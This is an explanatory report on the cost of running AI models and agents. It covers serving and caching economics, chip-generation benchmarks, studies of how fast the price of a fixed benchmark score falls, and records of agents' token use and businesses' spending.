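In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) built a test from 393 recorded sessions of SemiAnalysis staff using Claude Code. In runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. With inputs that long, reading adds substantially to the cost even though each input token is cheap. In the example, reading a 50,000-token record from scratch costs about 0.38 cents, slightly more than writing a 413-token reply. If 95% of the record is already stored, reading costs about 0.02 cents, but writing costs the same because the chip still loads the whole record for each new token.

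Keeping the records available is difficult because an agent's stored context takes up memory that other users could use while the agent waits for a tool to finish. Providers can move the context to the server's ordinary memory, which is larger and cheaper but slower. In the AgentX tests, a server with B300s handled 384 sessions at once, with 91% of the input already in the chips' own memory. A server with B200s, which have less memory, handled 196 sessions, with 73% of the input in the chips' memory and nearly 20% more in ordinary memory. Older H200s relied on ordinary memory so much at high loads that replies became unreasonably slow.

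A request also has to reach the chip that holds its record. In one test of the model MiniMax M3, requests often went to the wrong chip. The system reused 28.8% of the input when 96% was possible, so it had to process about 18 times as much input as necessary. Programming errors can do more harm than wasted processing because they can make the model's answers wrong. One serving program put stored data in the wrong places, and the model found a planted fact in only 2 of 128 long prompts. After a correction, it found the fact in all 128. The faulty version would still have scored as fast on a benchmark that only counted tokens.

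### What speed costs

Faster replies require smaller batches and splitting the model across more chips, which leaves each chip fewer weights to load. Erdil modeled this trade-off mathematically in 2025. If chips could exchange results instantly, a provider could quadruple the speed each time it doubled the cost per token. In practice, chips exchange results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes some microseconds. Beyond a certain number of chips, these delays outweigh the time saved on loading weights. For Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, Erdil puts the maximum at 189 tokens a second, on 24 H100s. Seven H100s would deliver 107 tokens a second at $0.27 per million tokens.

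Measured costs also rise steeply with speed. On B200s, Patel and colleagues put the cost of DeepSeek R1 at about $0.56 per million output tokens at 50 tokens a second per user and about $4 at 125, so 2.5 times the speed cost about seven times as much. Anthropic's "fast mode", introduced with Claude Opus 4.6, was similar, offering about 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price. SemiAnalysis reports that in another test, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second per user reduced each chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second.

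At the highest speeds, the main limit is no longer memory bandwidth but the time chips lose starting and coordinating thousands of small programs. Eight B200s could in theory load the active weights of GLM-5 about 3,000 times a second. The fastest result with conventional software on any NVIDIA system was 181 tokens a second, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. TileRT, which combines the small programs into one continuous program, reached 340 tokens a second on the same workload, but it can serve only one user at a time.

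An agent that works overnight can use the cheap, slow end of this range. Speed is worth paying for when something expensive would otherwise sit idle. For an agent that runs tests on a $3.3 million rack of GPUs, Patel and colleagues argue that a model running 2.5 times slower would require 2.5 times as many racks. This holds only if the racks spend nearly all their time waiting for the model.

### Newer chips

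The best independent evidence on chip generations comes from *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025), an open benchmark from SemiAnalysis, which has since renamed it InferenceX. It runs popular models on many kinds of chips and reruns the tests as software changes. Chip makers provide hardware and help tune the software, but anyone can inspect the code and results. The table compares the benchmark's results with NVIDIA's claims. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and H200.

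| Comparison | Workload | Reduction in cost per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell and Hopper, 40 tokens/s per user | DeepSeek R1, separate prompts | 9.7 times | Patel and colleagues |
| Blackwell and Hopper, 116 tokens/s per user | DeepSeek R1, separate prompts | 65 times | Patel and colleagues |
| B300 and H100 | Qwen3.5, agent sessions | 12 times | SemiAnalysis |
| GB300 and Hopper | Low-latency use | up to 35 times | NVIDIA's claim |
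| GB300 and H200 | Agent sessions | up to 10 times | NVIDIA's claim |

Both of NVIDIA's claims are within the range that SemiAnalysis measured, but the 35-fold figure, like the 65-fold gain, applies only at high speeds. Hopper systems can barely reach 116 tokens a second per user on this model, so they produce very little at that speed and almost any newer system looks far better. The 12-fold figure is a better guide to what a buyer running agents would gain, but SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* points out that the B300 ran at 4 bits and the H100 at 8, so the newer chip accounts for only part of that gain.

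Connections between chips explain another part. A GB200 rack links 72 GPUs directly, while an ordinary B200 server links eight. A large mixture-of-experts model can spread its weights over the whole rack, which leaves more memory for stored context and allows larger batches. At 60 tokens a second per user, each GPU in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as one in an ordinary server. At 130 tokens a second, batches were so small that the advantage disappeared.

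An older chip can be cheaper for agents than a newer one. For agent sessions with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 50 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lists the B300 and GB300 at about 1.1 cents per million tokens, roughly 50% more than the older B200. These costs are probably so low because almost all the tokens are reused input.

These comparisons use a large company's cost of owning the chips, so renters gain less than the comparisons show when scarcity raises the rent on newer chips.

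Software also changes the results. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the B200's output doubled at some speeds with one popular serving program. The H200's output didn't change over a similar period, because its software was already close to the chip's limit. Early measurements of a new chip therefore tend to understate what it will eventually deliver.

A second independent benchmark, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, counts how many agents a system can support at once. Mujtaba reports a 20-fold advantage for the GB300 over Hopper in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. NVIDIA claims that, at 160 tokens a second per user, its newer Vera Rubin system delivers up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 on agent sessions. The GB300 couldn't reach 200 tokens a second per user on the same kind of work in SemiAnalysis' *Inference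 Cost per Million Tokens*, so NVIDIA seems to have picked a speed near the GB300's limit.

### Energy per token

Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, cite estimates of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token, depending on model size. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million tokens would cost 1 to 20 cents.

Batching saves energy as well as chip time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the small model Qwen3-8B on a B200 and measured 6,449 joules per query when the chip handled one query at a time and 548 when it handled 64 at a time. The chip drew about 3.5 times as much power with the larger batch, but 64 queries shared it.

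The same study tracked progress in small models that can run on a personal computer. Their accuracy per watt, the share of queries answered correctly divided by average power, rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. The study attributes a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. The model factor, which is the gain at fixed hardware, matches the rise in the share of correct answers from 23.2% to 71.3%, so it doesn't mean that a token took a third as much energy. The hardware factor matches a fall in average power from about 290 to 170 watts.

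Power also doesn't measure how long an answer takes. Accuracy per joule, which includes time, rose 18-fold over 16 months. Better models again contributed about a factor of 3. Hardware contributed a factor of 5.9, because newer chips finished sooner and drew less power. These comparisons used single questions, run one at a time. In a smaller test with agents, data-centre chips got 2.4 to 3 times as much accuracy per joule as an Apple desktop computer running the same model.

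## Price records: what a fixed level of ability costs from year to year

The fixed-performance price is the lowest price of a given benchmark score. Cheaper chips, better-trained models and faster serving all lower it, and changes in providers' margins also affect it, so a record of the price shows the combined effect. The best recent estimates are that the price falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, though published figures range from less than 2 to 900. Over the same period, the best available models became more expensive to run on the same tests.

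### Prices per token

In *Welcome to LLMflation*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Appenzeller (2024) made an early estimate of how fast prices fell. He found the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. In November 2021 only GPT-3 reached that score, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later a small Llama model reached it at $0.06, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83%, the price fell 62-fold in about 20 months, or roughly 12-fold a year. The firm invests in AI companies and has a reason to favor this result, but the prices are public, and Epoch AI later recorded nearly the same fall in the price of matching GPT-3's score.

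Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI applied the idea to six benchmarks in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). They took the scores of well-known models as thresholds, listed the later models that matched each threshold at a record low price, and fitted a trend line to those prices. Depending on the threshold, the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year.

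One of Epoch AI's examples uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam with PhD-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12. The price fell 312-fold in 21 months, or about 27-fold a year. Epoch AI reports 40-fold a year because its fitted line starts above the first price and ends below the last. The score that models had to reach was also very low, since guessing among four answers gets 25%.

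The 900-fold figure seems to come from a series of only four models spanning seven months. GPT-4o scored 53% on the same exam in May 2024 at $7.50 per million tokens, and Phi 4 matched that score seven months later. The line fitted to the series falls about 50-fold over those seven months, which extrapolates to almost 900-fold over a full year. None of the series longer than a year fell at even a quarter of that rate, and Epoch AI itself doubted that the fastest declines would persist.

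### Prices per task

A price per token doesn't reflect how much a model writes. Erol and colleagues (2025) instead calculated the cost-of-pass, the expected cost of one correct answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cost-of-pass fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.2-fold on the harder AIME 2024.

Costs have fallen faster on coding tests. In WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, a model writes code and improves it over five rounds. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task, and by the summer of 2025 an open Llama model could match its score for $0.0014. Across score levels up to 55%, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months, which is a 64-fold fall each year. Other reasonable ways of fitting the trend give annual falls of 33- to 146-fold. The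 score levels aren't independent evidence, because one cheap new model often sets the lowest cost at several levels at once. The tests took place in mid-2025, so the costs of older open models may be lower than users paid when those models came out.

### The Price of Progress

Gundlach and colleagues built what they believe is the largest collection of benchmark prices. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens Epoch AI had recorded during its tests by the lowest token price available at the time. They recovered those token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025. Their largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. They also used a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes bugs in real software. The SWE-bench sample has only 21 prices for 19 models.

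They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

**log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time + error**

The logit of a score s is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% is a larger change in logit than going from 50% to 55%. The coefficient c gives the yearly change in cost for models with the same score.

The main analysis drops any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. The remaining models are ones that a buyer who cared only about score and cost might have chosen when they came out. The table gives the yearly fall in cost as a factor, with 90% confidence intervals.

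| Benchmark | Models not beaten by earlier ones | All models | Open-weight models not beaten by earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) | – |

The paper summarizes the first column as a 5- to 10-fold fall in price each year. The fall is smaller when all models are included, probably because many developers were aiming for speed or for skills that these benchmarks don't measure. Restricting the sample may also exaggerate the trend a little, since a model that is no better than an earlier one stays in the sample only if it is cheaper.

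Of the three benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified is the closest to an agent's work, but its result is the least certain. Only 13 data points remain after the restriction, and the interval includes both a rise in cost and a 32-fold fall, so the headline rate is based on exam questions.

### Hardware, competition and algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and host, to separate technical progress from shrinking margins. Hosts compete to serve the same model, so they can't charge much more than it costs them. If that is right, falling prices for these models reflect falling costs. Costs fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Dividing these figures by a yearly hardware gain of 1.43, taken from Rahman's chip-price trend, leaves 3.2 and 3.3. The researchers round this to 3 and call it algorithmic progress, which includes smaller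 models, lower precision and better scheduling of requests. They attribute the extra fall among closed models to competition.

Gundlach and colleagues treat Rahman's result as a 30% fall in cost, which gives a hardware factor of 1.43. If the result is a 30% rise in performance per dollar, as its title states, the factor should be 1.3. Using 1.3 raises the factor attributed to algorithms to about 3.6, which is still well inside its confidence interval.

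The competition factor looks less reliable. Dividing the price fall for all licences by the fall for open-weight models gives 1.15 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on AIME. A provider charges the same for a token whether the question is about chemistry or algebra, so a cut in margins should lower prices about equally on both tests. The gap between the two figures suggests that much of the AIME factor has another cause, such as developers of closed models getting better at competition mathematics for the same money.

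Open-weight prices can serve as a rough guide to cost. By Erdil's calculation for Llama 3, providers charged less than twice the GPU rent, and using the lowest price excludes hosts that charge extra for speed. But prices can also change for reasons unrelated to algorithms. Hosts with more customers can run larger batches, which lowers the cost per token. The cheapest host may also serve a compressed version of the model that would do worse than the version Epoch AI tested.

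GPU rents fell at about the pace of the hardware trend during most of the study's period, so the adjustment worked well enough. But rents rose sharply in early 2026, and anyone who extends the method to that year without using actual rents will mistake the increase for slower algorithmic progress.

The choice of models is the biggest weakness. With all open-weight models included, the GPQA cost fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the hardware trend alone would explain. Gundlach and colleagues point to a similar 3.1-fold gain in the energy study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, but that gain was in accuracy per watt and took two years, so it offers little support. The results also depend heavily on method. In the earlier version of the work, from 2025, Gundlach and colleagues used MMLU-Pro scores and found that open-weight prices fell 3- to 4-fold a year in a regression, but about 12-fold when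 they followed the cheapest model in each band of scores. A factor of 3 is a plausible estimate for algorithms, but anything from 1.5 to 7 would fit the data.

That earlier analysis found that input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices. Agents read far more than they write, so the cost of running them may have fallen faster than estimates based on ordinary questions suggest.

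### Newer estimates and broader indexes

*The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score, Emberson and Roodman search across models, reasoning settings and token limits for the cheapest way to reach it. A newer model on its lowest reasoning setting can therefore set the record for lowest cost. This may explain why they find a faster decline than *The Price of Progress* does.

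*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates, in its best-known example, that a model in OpenAI's o3 series cost about $0.30 per question when it scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the drop at 725-fold in under 18 months. That is at least 80-fold a year, six times the average rate in Roodman and Bye.

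All these studies track the cheapest model that reaches a given level of ability. Two economic studies instead estimate how price depends on quality across the whole market, and use that to calculate how prices changed at constant quality. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combines 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 64 benchmarks, and finds that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, find a fall of about 70% a year, using weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from most developers.

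| Study | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Tokens, cheapest model at two MMLU scores | 2021–2024 | about 10 times |
| Epoch AI (2025) | Tokens, record-low prices on six benchmarks | 2021–2025 | 9 to 900 times |
| Erol and colleagues | Correct answers on two mathematics tests | – | 3.2 and 24.5 times |
| WeirdML | Coding tasks, cheapest model at each score | 2023–2025 | 64 times |
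| Gundlach and colleagues | Whole benchmarks, models not beaten by earlier ones | April 2024–November 2025 | 5 to 12 times |
| Emberson and Roodman | Benchmark questions, cheapest model and setting | 2023–2026 | 13 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tokens, models on one marketplace | 2024–2026 | about 3.3 times |
| Zhu | Tokens, benchmarked models on sale | January 2025–July 2026 | about 1.7 times |

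Much of the spread comes from the different periods covered. Series that start in 2021 include the end of GPT-3's near-monopoly, when OpenAI cut the price from $60 to $20 per million tokens within ten months. Zhu's series starts after fairly capable models such as Phi 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had already become very cheap to use, which left less room for further falls. Even the lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell by only 37% a year. That index fell only in 2025 and did not fall from January to July 2026. The pause coincides with the rise in GPU rents, though Zhu does not test for a connection.

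The score level matters at least as much. In *The Price of Progress*, the cost of reaching the highest band of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. A new ability usually appears first in a large, expensive model, and developers then find cheaper ways to reproduce it within months. Once they have made the easy savings, the cost falls more slowly. A study that starts measuring when a score is first reached will therefore find a much faster fall than one that follows old scores for years.

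Small samples produce more extreme highs and lows. Gundlach and colleagues had almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI's 2025 study, and they counted tokens as well as token prices. For someone who runs agents and is willing to switch models, their range and the 13-fold estimate are the best guides to how fast costs can fall. A typical buyer probably sees a decline closer to the marketplace figure of 3.3.

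It is harder to establish whether the typical buyer's cost per finished task has fallen. Zhu tried to measure this, but the resulting intervals include both rises and falls. The calculation used token counts from a single measurement in summer 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so it doesn't contradict their result.

### Does the same score mean the same ability?

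A model can cheaply match an older model's benchmark score without matching its other abilities. Benchmark questions may leak into training data, which researchers call contamination, and developers may also deliberately train on similar questions. Appenzeller raised this problem in 2024 but still thought the overall trend was real.

In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Phi 4 sets the final and lowest price in 9 of the 21 series. This is a concern because Phi 4 was trained on text from larger models, and such training tends to help most with exam-style questions. Phi 4 sets no records in the four series based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

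Yet the price of matching a given Arena rating fell just as steeply. Matching GPT-4's rating cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.07 in October 2024, with a small Gemini model. Contamination can't explain that fall, because developers can't train a model in advance on the questions that strangers will ask. However, voters reward a pleasant style as well as correct answers.

Zhu measured how much suspect benchmarks affect a price index. Ten benchmarks link older and newer models on the capability scale. Zhu could test nine of them, and six behaved differently for models released in different years, as they would if newer models had seen the questions. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it changed the gaps in measured capability between them. The estimated yearly fall in price shrank from 59% to 32% under one treatment of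 measurement error, and from 40% to 29% under the treatment chosen in advance, though the second difference could be chance. Benchmarks can therefore rank models correctly and still exaggerate how much the price of a given ability has fallen.

Cheap models also tend to be less robust. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain writes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and that benchmarks tend to overstate their ability. He also expects that models below some minimum size can't be good general agents, however well developers train them. Brittleness is a bigger problem for an agent than for a model that answers one question, because a single odd mistake can spoil a long task.

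Fixed-performance prices leave out some abilities. *metrics of model ability* (2026), a note from METR, a group that tests AI agents, defines the measure as the smallest spending at which a model reaches a target score, so a model that never reaches the score has no price. A price record therefore begins only when some model first succeeds, and nobody can say how much the same result would have cost a year earlier.

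### The rising cost of the best models

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the benchmark. The range is rough because their regressions included only five to seven record-holders per benchmark. Tokens got cheaper over the same period, but the best models used far more of them.

OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2024. The average cost of testing a model has stayed flat or risen because newer models are larger and write longer chains of reasoning. Academic groups increasingly struggle to pay for independent tests.

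To estimate how much of the recent progress came from spending more, Gundlach and colleagues measured how quickly scores rose over time, then repeated the estimate with the cost of running the benchmark held fixed. On GPQA Diamond, among models not beaten by earlier ones, the yearly gain fell by about 48%, from 1.30 to 0.68 logits. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second.

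Gains on the other two benchmarks depended less on spending. The same adjustment removed about 15% of the gain on AIME and 19% on SWE-bench Verified. On AIME, $0.10 bought about the same score as $1.00 had three months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved models' performance in mathematics and coding without directly raising running costs.

The GPQA result is suggestive, but it depends on comparing many different models. Among the seven record-holders alone, controlling for cost did not change the rate of progress. Seven models are too few to be conclusive, especially when cost and release date rise together. The broader sample of 138 prices shows a drop of 39%, which is closer to the main result.

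### Ord and Denain on the cost of reasoning

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reasoning models have created a lasting expense. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which he thinks mainly teaches a model to make good use of longer reasoning. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but the extra tokens cost money every time the model is used.

Ord tested this by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier Sonnet that he took to be its base. The reasoning model scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. Better answers at the same length accounted for 6 points, and writing up to 30 times as many tokens accounted for the other 28. On GPQA Diamond, 9 points came from better answers at the same length and 15 from writing more tokens.

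He also compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times more computation for inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

In his reply, Denain agrees that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to improve a score, and that hard tasks may need more steps. But he thinks the burden shrinks over time, because the cost of any fixed result falls quickly after a model first achieves it. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. That December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million for about the same score.

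GPT-5.2 used almost nine times fewer tokens, but each one cost a little over three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months. That is about fivefold a year, the bottom of Denain's rough estimate of 5- to 10-fold. A job that first costs $50,000 would cost $2,000 two years later at the bottom of his range and $500 at the top.

Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, so Ord had to read slopes from a handful of points. In early 2025 reinforcement learning was still a small part of total training cost, and OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient. Better methods and more varied training tasks have probably improved the return on reinforcement learning since then.

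The price records support Denain's view when the task stays the same, and Ord's when the user always wants the best available result. A developer of agents may face both situations, running routine work on a cheap model and sending the hardest cases to the best one.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons the cost of running an agent can rise. The agent may take on larger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them, or the same job may require computation that costs more and more relative to a human's wage. The first kind of increase is harmless compared with the second. The rising cost of GPQA records can't come from larger jobs, since the questions never changed. The two causes are harder to separate for agents, and Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asks whether agents'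 hourly costs are rising as well.

### What providers charged in 2026

List prices for the best models have barely changed in five years. Appenzeller noted that GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in 2021 and that OpenAI charged the same for o1's output in late 2024. Claude Fable, from Anthropic's most capable line of models in 2026, costs $50 per million output tokens, according to *commodifying thinking*. That is ten times the price of Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5. The rising cost of using the best models therefore comes mainly from longer answers.

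The median price changed much more. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts it at about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 and less than $0.50 in early 2026. Individual input prices ranged from $0.01 for the smallest models to $150 for OpenAI's o1-pro. Most of the fall in the median probably came before 2025, because Zhu finds the average list price of benchmarked models rose about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. During that period, buyers were getting better models for roughly the same price per token.

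Customers can pay far less per token than the list price for output. Anthropic's average price of $0.75 per million tokens in late November 2026 was probably so low because most of the tokens agents use are input, much of it billed at a discount.

Providers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Zhang and colleagues found that closed-weight developers changed a version's list price in only 4.8% of months, so the fall in quality-adjusted prices came almost entirely from new releases. A company that keeps an agent on one model gets none of that saving. To benefit, it has to move the agent to a newer model and retest it. It will have to do this eventually anyway, because developers typically stop serving a version after about 16 months.

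## Usage records: how much computation agents consume at work

Tokens became cheaper in 2025 and 2026, but companies used so many more of them that their bills rose. Ramp's *How much do AI tokens cost businesses?* reports that token use by the company's customers grew 11-fold between January 2025 and April 2026 while their spending grew sixfold, so they paid about 46% less per token. Agents probably account for much of the growth, because they can use millions of tokens on a single task.

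### How a growing record adds up

An agent's program resends the whole record at every step, so if each step adds k tokens, the model reads k tokens at the first step, 2k at the second and nk at the last. Over n steps, that comes to:

**tokens read = k × n(n + 1) ÷ 2, or about kn² ÷ 2**

A task with twice as many steps makes the model read about four times as many tokens. Chats scale the same way, but they usually have few turns, and each turn adds little text. An agent can take hundreds of steps and add whole files to its record.

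Prompt caching makes this re-reading cheaper. *Tokalator* (2026) uses prices of $3 per million tokens for ordinary input, $3.75 for input that the provider stores, and $0.30 for input it has already stored. The table applies these prices to an agent that adds 1,000 tokens at each step. It excludes the charge for output.

| Steps | Tokens read | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
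|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 million | $3.83 | $0.56 |
| 100 | 5.1 million | $15.15 | $1.86 |
| 200 | 20.1 million | $60.30 | $6.72 |

Caching cuts the cost by 85% to 89% here, but a task with four times as many steps still costs 12 times as much. Providers may keep a cached record for only five minutes, and if a person takes longer than that to reply, the model has to process the whole record again.

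An agent's program can also drop old parts of the record. If it keeps only the last few steps, the number of tokens read grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its square. But the agent may need what the program dropped. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) that removed 38.4% of the tokens in the output of an agent's tools. The bill rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra steps to work out what was missing and read it again.

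### What agents read during real work

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) gives an unusually complete usage record for an agent that spent eight days in August 2026 building and running the study's software. The agent read 1.66 billion tokens over about 3,600 turns, an average of 460,000 per turn, and 97.1% of the tokens came from the cache. At the prices in the table above, this input would have cost about $670, compared with almost $5,000 without caching.

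Such totals greatly overstate the arithmetic. On a model with 100 billion active parameters, processing 1.66 billion tokens from scratch would take about 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the two-FLOP rule. The 49 million new tokens would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP, 34 times less. The provider's cost falls by a smaller factor because the chip still has to load the stored record.

*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) tracked how the record grows over 23 long sessions. The average turn read 70,000 cached tokens in the first tenth of a session and 372,000 in the last tenth, while the amount of text the agent wrote per turn hardly changed. Across all the work in the study, output made up 0.36% of tokens, and fresh input and output together made up 0.38%. A count that leaves out cached tokens can therefore be about 260 times smaller than one that includes them. Published figures for tokens per task are comparable only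 if cached tokens are counted the same way in each.

At one company, requests to Claude Opus averaged about 480,000 input tokens, according to *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026). In a controlled study reported in *MemoSync* (2026), developers in one group used an average of 24 million tokens each over four sessions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested agents on bugs that required changes in several places. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3.1 million agent calls at JetBrains, which makes software development tools.

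| Record | Share read from the cache | Input tokens per output token |
|---|---|---|
| *Re-Reading Is Not Free* | 95% of all tokens | about 280 |
| *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* | 97% of input | – |
| *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* | 99% of input | about 760 |
| *MemoSync*, one group | 96% of all tokens | about 90 |
| *Beyond Accuracy*, Claude Code | 96% of input | – |
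| Agarwal and colleagues, median call | – | about 400 |

### How much the same task can vary

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) claim in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that agents use 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code. They ran eight models on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. All the models used the same agent program and tried each bug four times. Smith (2026) repeats the claim in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, a summary for Stanford's Digital Economy Lab.

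On average, an agent's attempt took 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat with several turns and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question. But the chats came from a separate collection of conversations about coding problems, so the comparison is between different kinds of work and doesn't show how many more tokens an agent needs to get the same result. The difference in cost is smaller than the difference in tokens because most of the agent's input is cached. Even so, cached input was the largest part of the cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only model for which the paper gives a detailed breakdown.

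In the same study, one attempt to fix a bug could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another, but that was an extreme case. The highest token count among a model's four attempts was typically about twice the lowest.

It is hard to predict how many tokens a task will use. Almost 7% of the bugs that experts expected to take less than 15 minutes took more tokens to fix than the average bug they expected to take over an hour. When Bai and colleagues asked the agents to forecast their own token use, the correlation between forecasts and actual use was at most 0.39, and most forecasts were too low.

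Accuracy rose slightly from a model's cheapest attempt at a bug to its second cheapest, then levelled off in more expensive attempts. In the costlier attempts, agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. Some of the extra cost came from agents continuing to work on bugs they failed to fix. On the 100 bugs that no model fixed, Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens per bug than on the bugs that every model fixed, while GPT-5 used less than half a million more.

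The amount of computation used also depends on the model and the agent program. On average, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per bug than GPT-5, and the difference persisted on the 230 bugs that all eight models fixed. Agarwal and colleagues cite a separate test in which the cost of a finished software feature varied by a factor of about 2.5 between agent programs using the same model.

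### Prices paid and total bills

In April 2026, Ramp's customers paid an average of $0.62 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose list price for input was $3. Ramp attributes the difference to caching. The same customers paid more for GPT-4o, an older model, than for GPT-5.5 ($2.31 versus $1.42), probably because fewer of GPT-4o's tokens came from agents re-reading their records.

The average price per token can fall simply because agents account for more of the tokens. In *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026), a co-founder of OpenRouter gives this as one cause of the recent decline. Companies have also moved to cheaper models, and developers have cut prices. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. Developers seldom reprice a model already on sale, but OpenAI cut the price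 of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% after launch, according to *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026).

Use kept growing as prices fell. Goldman Sachs estimated in late September that total demand for tokens had grown about 18-fold since December 2025, though demand for the most profitable frontier models grew only half as fast. Among Ramp's customers, spending on tokens was flat in August and September even as use increased. Spending rose slightly in October as prices fell a further 21% in about a month, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026).

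These totals mostly reflect a small number of heavy users. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue from companies. In October, the median firm among the top 1% of spenders paid $10,200 per employee, while the median firm overall paid $16.32. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%.

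Ramp's index draws on card and bill payments by more than 70,000 American businesses, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, but its growth figures depend on what Ramp counts. The sixfold rise in spending over 15 months covers businesses that connected their AI accounts to Ramp. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* gives a 13-fold rise in average monthly token spending over 12 months.

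### Budgets and metered pricing

Uber used up its annual Claude Code budget in four months, Axios reports in *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). It then capped token spending at $1,500 a month per employee, according to Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026), which also cites reports that an employee at another business spent over $150,000 on tokens in a month.

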